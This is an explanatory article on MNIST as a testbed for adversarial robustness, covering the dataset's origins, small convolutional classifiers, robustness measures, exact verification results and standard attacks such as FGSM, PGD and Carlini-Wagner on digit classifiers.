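# MNIST as a testbed for adversarial robustness, and whether its results hold for safety-critical vision

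## The digit images, the classifiers and the measures of robustness

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with a label from 0 to 9. Researchers have trained and tested image classifiers on it since the 1990s, and many now use it to study adversarial robustness. A classifier is robust in this sense if it keeps giving the right answer when someone alters the image slightly to make it fail. These researchers are usually concerned with systems that read road signs or help to land aircraft, which rely on larger networks of the same general kind. They disagree about how much of what they learn on digits holds for those systems. Some consider MNIST a sound place to test methods, since small images allow exact answers. Others think its stark images make defences look stronger than they are, or doubt that small pixel changes are a good measure of safety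 on any dataset.

### Where the images come from

The M in MNIST stands for "Modified", and NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that collected the handwriting. NIST issued its digits in two batches, a training batch written by Census Bureau employees and a test batch written by high-school students. The students' digits are much harder to read, so training a classifier on the first batch and testing it on the second partly measures the difference between the two groups of writers. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes how the makers of MNIST mixed the batches to remove this problem. They put digits by 250 of the students into a new training set and digits by the other 250 into a new test set, then added census workers' digits to bring each set up to 60,000 images. The experiments used all the training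 images but only 10,000 of the test images, which became the standard test set.

The other 50,000 test images were lost until Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, rebuilt them from the NIST originals. They also traced the surviving images to their writers. Students wrote 5,001 of the standard test images, and just 48 census employees wrote the other 4,999, which are so clean that they add little to error rates. The recovered digits made it possible to check whether 25 years of publications on the same 10,000 images had inflated the scores. A convolutional network of 1990s design misclassified 0.82% of the standard test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones. That gap is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty, and Yadav and Bottou conclude that the published ranking of methods is still broadly reliable, even if the absolute figures are slightly off.

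The original NIST images contain only pure black and pure white. The makers of MNIST shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which produced grey values along the edges of the strokes, and then placed it in a field of 28 by 28 pixels with its centre of mass in the middle. Each image has 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white) that researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The digit is light on a black background. Since the box covers 400 pixels and the strokes fill only part of it, every image has at least 384 pixels that are exactly zero, which helps some defences.

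A few labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 100 suspicious test images and showed each one to five people. For 15 images, fewer than three of the five people accepted the official label. A majority agreed on a different digit for ten of these images, and the other five images had no clear answer. The error rate is therefore 0.15%, or somewhat more if the algorithm missed any errors, compared with 0.54% for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs) and 5.83% for ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs).

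Ambiguous images are more common than mislabelled ones. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six judgements per image on a subset of MNIST and let annotators answer "unsure". The annotators were unanimous on 60% of the images, and the majority view differed from the official label on about 3%. These shares may not hold for the whole dataset.

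### A small convolutional classifier

The classifiers in this field turn 784 pixel values into ten scores in a few arithmetic steps. An example in the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) has one convolution layer with 20 filters, a pooling layer and a fully connected layer of 100 units. The sizes below assume filters of 5 by 5 pixels, a typical choice.

The convolution layer slides each filter, a 5 by 5 grid of weights, across the image. At every position it multiplies the 25 pixels under the grid by the 25 weights, sums the products and adds a constant. The grid fits in 24 by 24 positions, so each filter produces a 24 by 24 map of numbers, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as the edge of a slanting stroke. Each filter uses the same weights and constant at every position, so 20 filters need only 520 trainable values to produce 11,520 outputs.

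A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a step like this between them, several layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to one, and the network would be a linear classifier. LeCun et al. measured an error rate of 12% for a linear classifier on MNIST.

Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each 2 by 2 block of a map. The maps shrink to 12 by 12, and the exact position of a stroke matters less. The fully connected layer takes 100 different weighted sums of the 2,880 numbers that remain, again followed by ReLU, and a last layer takes ten weighted sums of those 100. The ten results are the logits, one raw score for each digit, and the classifier's answer is the digit with the highest logit. Softmax finally converts the logits into ten positive numbers that add up to 1. If z(k) is the logit of digit k, its probability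 is

p(k) = exp z(k) / (exp z(0) + exp z(1) + … + exp z(9)).

Training adjusts the weights, about 290,000 of them in this example, so that the labelled digit gets a high probability on the training images.

The textbook network classifies slightly more than 98% of the test images correctly. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) reports 98.46% for a convolutional classifier that took about five minutes to train on an ordinary workstation. The classifier got eights wrong most often and zeros least often. LeNet-5, the best-known network of the 1990s, has about 60,000 trainable parameters. It uses smooth S-shaped functions where modern networks use ReLUs, and it takes local averages where they take maxima. LeCun et al. measured an error rate of 0.95% for LeNet-5, and 0.8% after they added distorted copies of the training images.

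Better training recipes have cut the errors further. An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, trained 30 copies each of several simple designs and found average accuracies between 99.5% and 99.7%, or 30 to 50 mistakes on the test set. They reached 99.87% by letting several networks vote, and 99.91%, or nine mistakes, when they picked the voters by their test scores. Human checkers rejected 15 of the official labels, so at least six of that ensemble's "correct" answers match a label that most of the checkers did not accept. Ordinary accuracy on MNIST is now too high for a meaningful comparison of the best classifiers.

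### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

A network can classify ordinary test images accurately and still fail on images that differ from them very little. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a network and a human classify an image x alike, an adversarial example is another image x′, within a set distance of x, that the human still puts in the same class but the network does not. In practice, researchers rarely ask a human to classify x′. They assume that a change within the permitted distance does not alter which digit the image shows, which is reasonable for a clean 7 but less so for a digit whose label people already disagree about.

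A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker has the network's weights, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit images and read the answers. A classifier that is robust under one threat model may do badly under another.

Most work measures the size of a change to an image in one of three ways, each calculated from the 784 pixel differences. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. These measures can rank the same changes differently. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three measures, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L-infinity of 0.1.

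The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change the threat model allows. Unless stated otherwise, ε here is an L-infinity bound on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so each pixel may change independently by up to ε as long as it stays within that range. Work on MNIST often uses an ε of 0.1 or 0.3.

| Original pixel | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
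| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| White (1) | 0.9 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

When each pixel can change by up to 0.1, a person may notice faint mottling in the background. At 0.3 the mottling is an obvious dark grey texture, but most digits stay easy to read because pixels that were black reach at most 0.3, which is still much darker than the 0.7 to which fully white stroke pixels can fall.

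Papers on photographs usually state the bound in steps of 1/255, the spacing between adjacent stored brightness levels. On that scale, the MNIST bounds of 0.1 and 0.3 are 25.5/255 and 76.5/255. They can include half steps because most attacks and proofs treat pixel values as continuous, although an image file stores whole numbers. A common bound for colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03, so the MNIST bound of 0.3 is nearly ten times as large.

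### Margin and confidence

Margin and confidence describe how decisive a wrong answer is. The margin between two classes is the logit of one minus the logit of the other, and the confidence of an answer is the softmax probability of the chosen class. A confident error is a wrong answer with high confidence, for which 90% is a convenient threshold.

A short derivation connects the two quantities. Let w be the wrong class that the network chooses, and let m(j) = z(w) − z(j) be its lead over another class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp z(w) gives

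confidence = 1 / (1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−m(j)) over the nine other classes.

The confidence is at least 0.9 exactly when S is at most 1/9. All nine terms of S are positive, so none of them can then exceed 1/9, which means w must lead every other class by at least ln 9, about 2.2. A lead of at least ln 81, about 4.4, over every other class guarantees at least 90% confidence, because each term is then at most 1/81 and the nine together are at most 1/9.

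When the lead is between 2.2 and 4.4, the outcome depends on the other classes. A lead of 3 over all nine other classes gives a confidence of 69%, while a lead of 3 over one class and 10 over the other eight gives 95%. The two thresholds are useful because a lead is the difference between two outputs, which is much easier to reason about than a ratio of exponentials.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average, so that about nine in ten of its answers at 90% confidence are correct. Pavlovic and colleagues note that small networks often come close to this and that larger ones are often worse. Softmax does not guarantee calibration. If the top class's logit is ln 9 above the second's and the other classes have negligible probability, doubling every logit leaves the answer unchanged but raises the confidence from 90% to almost 99%. Training also tends to raise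 confidence, because the usual objective keeps improving as the labelled digit's lead grows, even after the answer is correct.

Softmax also divides a total probability of 100% among the ten digits when the image shows a letter or a smudge. LeCun et al. wanted their system to reject such inputs, and partly for that reason gave LeNet-5 output units that measure the distance to a stylised picture of each character. Most later classifiers have no equivalent. Even a well-calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy only on average, over images like those in the training set. An attacker searches for exceptions, and the classifier's answer on an adversarial example is wrong however confident it is.

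### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Researchers want to know what share of test images a classifier gets right and would still get right after any change within the bound. They cannot try every change, so they look for upper and lower limits on that share.

One way to measure robustness is to attack the network and report its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. A successful attack shows that the network can be fooled on that image, but a failed one leaves the question open because a better attack might succeed. Huang and colleagues write that attack techniques cannot certify a network because they provide no clear evidence of assurance. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

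The other way to measure robustness is to prove it with a verifier. This is a program that tries to show that no image within the bound changes the network's answer, or else to find one that does. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. A proof can fail even where the network is robust, because the verifier ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy.

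Suppose a network classifies 990 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. An attack with ε = 0.1 finds adversarial examples for 60 of those, which leaves 930 and a robust accuracy of 93%. A verifier proves that 880 images have no adversarial example at this ε, so the certified accuracy is 88%. The attack and the verifier both failed on the remaining 50 images. If 20 of them do have an adversarial example that the attack missed, the true robust accuracy is 91%. A stronger attack could lower the 93% to 91%, and a stronger verifier could raise the 88% to 91%, but neither can go past 91%. Readers need both numbers to know how far either one could be from the true figure.

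Both measures count narrow and emphatic mistakes alike. They can be restricted to confident errors by counting an image as a failure only if some change within the bound gives a wrong class at least 90% confidence. A proof that no wrong class can lead every other class by ln 9 rules out a confident error on that image, and a single altered image on which a wrong class leads every other by ln 81 establishes one. If the largest possible lead falls between these values, the softmax probabilities are needed to determine whether a confident error is possible.

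## The case for MNIST: exact answers at low cost

Most networks have some test images that no attack has succeeded on and no verifier has proved safe. For small digit classifiers, researchers can sometimes determine whether an attack is possible on each of these images, which is largely why people who build verifiers value MNIST. They also like it because near-perfect ordinary accuracy lets them study robustness on its own, and because experiments on digits take little compute to repeat and are easy to compare. Another argument is that a method which fails on digits is unlikely to work on harder images.

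### Exact answers need small networks

Verification is hard because each ReLU has two states, depending on whether its input is positive or negative. If every ReLU's state is known, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the problem as NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Solvers at the time could handle only very small examples. *Learning to Split* (2025) still cites this result to explain why verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

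Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier, one that would decide every case given enough time, and ran it on a small convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. The classifier had gone through certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove. At ε = 0.1 the verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. This was the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier. Verifying the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors, roughly as long as it takes to train such a network on one graphics card.

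Tjeng and colleagues did the same for three more networks of this design, each trained for a larger bound. The table gives the share of test images that each network gets wrong. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a strong standard attack.

| ε | No change to the image | Under the PGD attack | Exact worst case | Upper limit from earlier proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
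| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.1, the attack missed 27 of the 10,000 images. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976, and the earlier proofs were off by even more. Without the exact figures, nobody could have known how much of the gap between the two came from the attack and how much from the proofs.

Exact verification can fail even on a small network. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a network of the same design after adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 136 seconds. Even with a limit of 20 minutes per image, they could only narrow the true error to between 4.21% and 7.21%. A ReLU adds cases to check only if its input can be positive for some permitted images and negative for others.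 Certified training left an average of 121 such ReLUs per image, and adversarial training left 546. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and training has a large effect on how close a network comes to it.

This argument also supports small networks in general, not digits in particular. Katz and colleagues demonstrated their early verifier, *Reluplex* (2017), on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each, far fewer than the digit classifier above. MNIST's advantage is that a small network can do the task well. The design in the table misclassifies 1.89% of unaltered digits when trained for ε = 0.1. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it misclassifies 39.14%, even when trained for a bound of only 2/255. Tjeng and colleagues could measure the CIFAR-10 network's robustness almost exactly, but few people would want to use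 a classifier with that error rate.

### Ordinary accuracy near the ceiling

Robustness is easier to study on MNIST because good classifiers are almost always right on its unaltered images. Nearly all their failures under attack are therefore due to the attack. On a harder dataset, attack failures mix with ordinary mistakes, and a better score under attack may only mean that the network has become more accurate in general.

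The figures from Tjeng and colleagues partly support this. An image the network misclassifies unperturbed also counts as an adversarial error, because the threat model allows the image to be left unchanged. These ordinary mistakes make up 43% of the exact adversarial error of the MNIST network trained for ε = 0.1. The share is about 78% for the CIFAR-10 network of the same design, and 94% for a much larger CIFAR-10 network at a bound of 8/255.

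Still, 43% is high for a dataset considered nearly solved. Training for robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy even on digits, and the ordinary error in the table reaches 11.40% at ε = 0.3. The reduction depends on the method, since the adversarially trained network misclassified only 0.96% of unaltered digits at ε = 0.1. Anyone comparing defences at the larger bounds needs to report both ordinary and adversarial errors, as they would for photographs.

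### A shared reference

MNIST was already a routine test for image classifiers when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial examples in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They used digits as well as photographs, and so did Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced a fast attack. Researchers building verifiers later used MNIST also. Tjeng and colleagues compared their program with Reluplex on digits rather than on aircraft networks, and found that their program was 100 to 1,000 times faster. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) called robustness questions of this kind the "de-facto standard benchmarks" for verification, and used three convolutional networks trained on MNIST in its experiments.

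Researchers share trained networks as well as images, which further reduces the work of comparing methods. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) reports an attempt to speed up existing verifiers. The experiments required no training because they used one digit network from the verifier Neurify and two from the verifier DeepZ. They ran each tool with and without the speed-up on the first 100 test images. The digit network in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) comes from the files that accompany Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. It was not trained for robustness, and a perturbation budget of 0.01 was enough to make it fail. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) covers a network from a public contest in which Madry and colleagues invited others to find adversarial examples for digits.

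Some of these networks have been used for years. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses a published digit classifier that is probably the one in the table. It has the same layers, was also trained for ε = 0.1, and has an accuracy of 98.11%, which exactly matches the table's 1.89% error.

Reuse on this scale has drawbacks. In a test on 100 images, each image counts for one percentage point, so small differences between methods mean little. Developers can also tune their tools to well-known networks, and those tools may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

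### Digits in the 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost and award points for each correct proof and each valid counterexample. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still use MNIST for their example of a problem, which consists of a classifier, an image, a value of ε and a time limit. MNIST classifiers appear in at least three of the 2026 contest's 30 benchmark sets. Those three sets were also in the 2025 contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

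The distribution-shift set tests whether a classifier correctly labels slanted digits. A generator joined to an MNIST classifier takes an image and a few numbers that control the shear, and produces a slanted version for the classifier to label. The verifier keeps the original image fixed and has to prove that the classifier labels every resulting image correctly as those numbers vary within a small region. Changing the slant is closer to real variation in handwriting than changing each pixel independently, although the proof only covers slants that the generator can produce.

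The CORA set tests how fast verifiers are. Its networks all have seven layers of 250 neurons and are trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset, one network has standard training and two have training meant to make proofs easier. Verifiers get about 30 seconds per problem, because its proposers consider waits of several days hard to justify, particularly in safety-critical work.

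The Relusplitter set tests how verifiers handle undecided ReLUs, those that could be active or inactive, which slowed Tjeng and colleagues on the adversarially trained network. Relusplitter is a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs while computing the same function. One of the set's four sources is MNIST_FC, an older competition set with three fully connected digit networks. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists 90 problems in MNIST_FC, 11 of which have unknown answers.

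The next table shows how many problems the two best verifiers and SuperSimple each solved. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that tries an attack and then a quick approximate proof. The CORA and Relusplitter figures include problems from other datasets.

| Set | Part that uses MNIST | Problems | Two best verifiers | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The only network | 72 | 72 | 61 |
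| CORA | 3 of 9 networks | 180 | 152 | 147 |
| Relusplitter | 1 of 4 sources | 120 | 120 | 52 |

Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, suggests that a benchmark is of limited value for measuring progress once a program like this solves almost all of it. On the CORA set, SuperSimple came within five problems of the winners, while each winner left 28 unsolved. The Relusplitter paper similarly says that existing benchmarks are often too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart, and its solution is to make old problems harder. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) instead generated new MNIST problems and discarded any that could be solved within a set time, which left 90.

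Digit problems can therefore still be hard for verifiers, but increasingly because someone designed them to be. Kaulen also proposed a new set of problems for the 2026 contest that are hard for the best current verifier, and all the images in it are colour photographs.

### What a failure on digits rules out

MNIST digits come in ten classes on a plain background and vary much less than road scenes do. If a method fails on them, it seems reasonable to drop it before spending money on larger experiments. MNIST is therefore a useful filter, but researchers learn much less from a success on digits than from a failure.

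Suppose that 10 out of 100 new defences would work on photographs, and that nine of those 10 also work on digits. Of the other 90, suppose 60 work on digits. A defence that fails on digits then has a 1 in 31 chance, or about 3%, of working on photographs. One that passes has a 9 in 69 chance, or about 13%, barely better than the 10% chance it had before the test. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever digits are easy enough for many bad methods to pass.

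Verifiers have also had trouble with larger networks. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) reports that Tjeng and colleagues' program could handle two shallow digit networks but did not scale well to networks complex enough to be useful. Deeper networks and convolutional layers made it much slower. Tjeng and colleagues' program had handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, but only after the network had undergone certified training.

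Comparisons between methods may carry over from MNIST to other datasets better than absolute results do. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) presents a new way to split proofs about how several runs of a network relate to each other. The method solved about twice as many problems as competing methods on one set of digit networks. On German road signs, it solved 33 problems, while the two alternatives solved 23 and 24. Its consistent advantage did not extend to the CIFAR networks in the same comparison.

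A failure on digits can also mislead if the test was unfair. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* reports that its two shallow networks were not very robust even after adversarial training, and attributes this to their having few layers and no convolution. Rejecting adversarial training on that evidence would have been a mistake, since it worked considerably better on the convolutional digit network that Tjeng and colleagues tested. Researchers need to rule out problems with the network or the training before they blame the method.

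MNIST provides stronger evidence when the claim under test is supposed to hold for every network, because a single counterexample refutes it. *No Soundness in the Real World* challenges the claim that a verifier's guarantees still hold once a network is in use. The researchers added hidden components to their digit classifier that respond to the way a computer rounds numbers. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Leading verifiers failed to account for all the ways such networks could behave on different machines. Because the networks were deliberately altered, the experiment cannot show how often this happens by accident, but the flaw in the guarantee does not depend on the images being digits.

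## How confident errors are found within a perturbation bound

A single altered image can disprove a claim that a classifier is robust, but there are too many possible images to check them all. Even if each of the 784 pixels had only two permitted values, there would be about 10²³⁶ images. Attackers therefore treat the search as an optimisation problem. They calculate how the network's output responds to each pixel, then change the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error.

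### Smallest change or most confident error

There are two ways to set up the problem. A smallest-change search looks for the nearest image that the network gets wrong:

minimise the distance between x and x′, such that the network misclassifies x′ and every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1.

A fixed-bound search sets ε first and looks for the worst image within it:

maximise the lead of a wrong class on x′, such that no pixel differs from x by more than ε and every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1.

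A search for the nearest misclassified image ends at the boundary between two classes, where their logits are practically equal, so neither class can have a probability much above 50%. To find a confident error, an attacker has to move further from the original image x, either by using the whole perturbation bound or by requiring the wrong class's logit to exceed every other logit by a minimum amount.

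Many fixed-bound attacks maximise the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is usually minus the logarithm of the correct digit's probability. This makes the correct digit less likely without favouring any particular wrong one. If the network ends up evenly split between 4 and 9 on an image of a 7, the loss is high but the network is not confident in either answer. To find confident errors, an attacker can run a "targeted" attack for each of the nine wrong digits and keep the most confident result. These attacks can still miss an image that produces a more confident error, and only a verifier can rule that out.

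### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack still in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the network, then works backwards to get the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 784 pixels. Every pixel then moves by the full ε, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative:

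x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Finally, the attacker clips x′ by setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The method ignores the size of each slope because an L-infinity bound lets every pixel change by ε, regardless of the changes to other pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the attack's success to small effects adding up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have a mean absolute value of m, moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

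Suppose a linear scorer chooses between two digits using 784 weights with a mean absolute value of 0.05, and gives the correct digit a margin of 3 on some image. With two classes, its confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 95%. If we ignore clipping, a perturbation with an ε of 0.1 can lower the margin by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92, which is enough to reverse the answer.

| ε | Shift | Margin of the correct digit | Answer and confidence |
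|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | Correct, 95% |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.04 | Correct, 74% |
| 0.1 | 3.92 | −0.92 | Wrong, about 71% |
| 0.2 | 7.84 | −4.84 | Wrong, about 99% |

The answer first changes at an ε of about 0.077, which is the value a smallest-change search would find. For a wrong answer with 90% confidence, the wrong class must lead by ln 9, or about 2.2, which takes an ε of about 0.133.

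Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight had magnitude 0.05 and each pixel moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the pixels' contributions would mostly cancel. The typical shift would be 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the attack's shift.

Clipping weakens the attack on digits because it resets to 0 any black pixel the attack tries to darken, so that pixel adds nothing to the shift. Every MNIST image has at least 384 black pixels. If an image has exactly that many and the attack needs to darken half of them, 192 pixels contribute nothing and the shift at ε = 0.1 falls to 2.96. The scorer then keeps a margin of 0.04 and still gives the correct answer. At ε = 0.2 the attack still succeeds, but the scorer gives the wrong answer with 95% confidence instead of 99%. Most digits have more black pixels than this minimum, and clipping also cancels any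 attempt to brighten fully white pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They justify that large bound by noting that MNIST pixels mostly record either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM finds the worst change for a linear scorer, but a network with ReLUs is only linear in patches. The slope changes whenever a ReLU switches between its two states, so one large step can miss errors along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slope again after each one:

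1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel by a small amount α in the harmful direction.
3. Project the image back into the permitted region by returning any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit.
4. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from other random images and keep the worst result.

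For example, when ε is 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.05 can range from −0.05 to 0.15, and clipping narrows this to between 0 and 0.15. If the pixel has reached 0.145 and the next step adds 0.01, projection reduces it from 0.155 to 0.15.

Random restarts help projected gradient descent (PGD) because a run can get stuck at an image where every small step lowers the model's loss, even though an error exists elsewhere within the perturbation bound. An image counts as robust only if every run fails to find an error, so extra restarts can lower measured robust accuracy but never raise it. Madry and colleagues, who popularised PGD, also used it to generate the examples for adversarial training.

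### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, take the smallest-change approach and add a way to ask for confidence. They designed separate attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity. In simplified form, each one chooses a target class t and solves

minimise distance(x, x′) + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(highest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

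The second term falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once the target's score is higher by κ. After that, the attack can only improve by reducing the distance. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails, so the attacker searches for the value of c that gives the smallest successful change.

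With κ = 0, the result is a borderline error. With κ = ln 81, about 4.4, a successful attack gives the target class at least 90% confidence among ten digits. If the attack changes no pixel by more than ε, it shows that a confident error exists within the bound. A larger κ also makes the altered images more likely to fool other networks, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

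Carlini and Wagner's attacks fooled classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with smaller image changes than earlier attacks needed. In one extreme case, they fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### AutoAttack and attacks that use only outputs

PGD can fail because of a poor step size or too few steps. AutoAttack, a package by Croce and Hein, reduces this risk by running several attacks with preset settings. It includes versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and a random search that needs only the network's output scores. An image counts as robust if every attack fails.

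Attackers without access to the weights cannot calculate a gradient directly. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the network's probabilities, from label-based attacks, which use only its top answer. A score-based attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 784 extra queries per step on an MNIST digit, or can try random changes and keep the ones that help. A label-based attacker can start from an image that the network already gets wrong and move it towards the original as long as the answer stays wrong.

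In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network and then tries them on the target, so making them requires no queries to the target. When Goodfellow and colleagues made FGSM examples on an adversarially trained digit network, an ordinary network of the same kind misclassified 40.9% of them.

### Results on undefended digit classifiers

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, attacked a small, undefended convolutional digit classifier. After two training passes over the data, it classified 98.63% of the unaltered test images correctly. Their PGD attack took 20 steps of 0.01 from one random start.

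| ε | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 97.67% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 97.58% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

At ε = 0.10, the undefended network has an error rate of 24.86% under PGD, and a stronger attack might raise it further. The certified network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had an exact worst-case error of 4.38% at the same bound. This difference cannot be seen from ordinary accuracy, since the undefended network is slightly better on unaltered digits.

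Hummel and colleagues could have made their PGD attack stronger. Twenty steps of 0.01 can raise a black pixel that starts at 0 to no more than 0.2, so the attack cannot use the whole bound at ε = 0.30, although accuracy there is already low. At ε = 0.15, five runs with different random starts gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. If an image counted as robust only when the model classified it correctly in all five runs, accuracy would be at most 32.36%, and possibly much lower.

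These accuracies do not show how many of the errors are confident. In the one example that Hummel and colleagues describe in detail, the network correctly classifies a 7 with 99.86% confidence. After an FGSM attack at ε = 0.15, it classifies the same digit as a 1 with 70.69% confidence. The researchers call this "confidently wrong", but 70.69% is well below a 90% threshold.

Goodfellow and colleagues reported average confidence for FGSM at ε = 0.25. A shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper "maxout" network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified fewer of them, 89.4%, but with an average confidence of 97.6%. Since that average is only 2.4 points below 100%, at most 24% of the maxout network's errors can have had confidence below 90%.

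In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) changed a 9 so that a simple digit network read it as a 4 with 93% confidence. They developed their attack for a neutrino detector, where some measurements are more uncertain than others. It minimises the sum of two penalties, one for changing the input and one for leaving the original answer's score high. The penalty for changing a measurement is smaller when its uncertainty is larger. For digits, they set each pixel's uncertainty in proportion to its brightness, so changing bright strokes adds little penalty, while black pixels have zero uncertainty and effectively have to stay as they are. The attack has no fixed ε, and they did not keep the altered pixels within the original grey range, so their 93% is not comparable with the results above.

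### Fooling images

A network can also be confident about an image that does not look like a digit. Such fooling images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since they do not start from a real digit and have no correct answer. Gupta and colleagues make them with a simple score-based search. They start from a black image, change randomly chosen pixels to random values one at a time, and keep each change only if it raises the probability of the target class.

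On LeNet trained on MNIST, this search reached 99.68% confidence after changing about 165 pixels (about 21% of the image). Gupta and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which more elaborate searches reached 99.99% confidence on the same type of network. This search needed about an eighth as many queries as those did.

To defend against fooling images, Gupta and colleagues added a class for them to three ImageNet classifiers and retrained only the last layer. Their search still succeeded when they allowed it more queries. Robustness within ε of real digits does not protect against fooling images either, because they lie far outside that region.

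### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Most of these attacks depend on a useful gradient. A defence that hides the gradient can make them fail without removing the errors, so a high robust accuracy may be very weak evidence of robustness.

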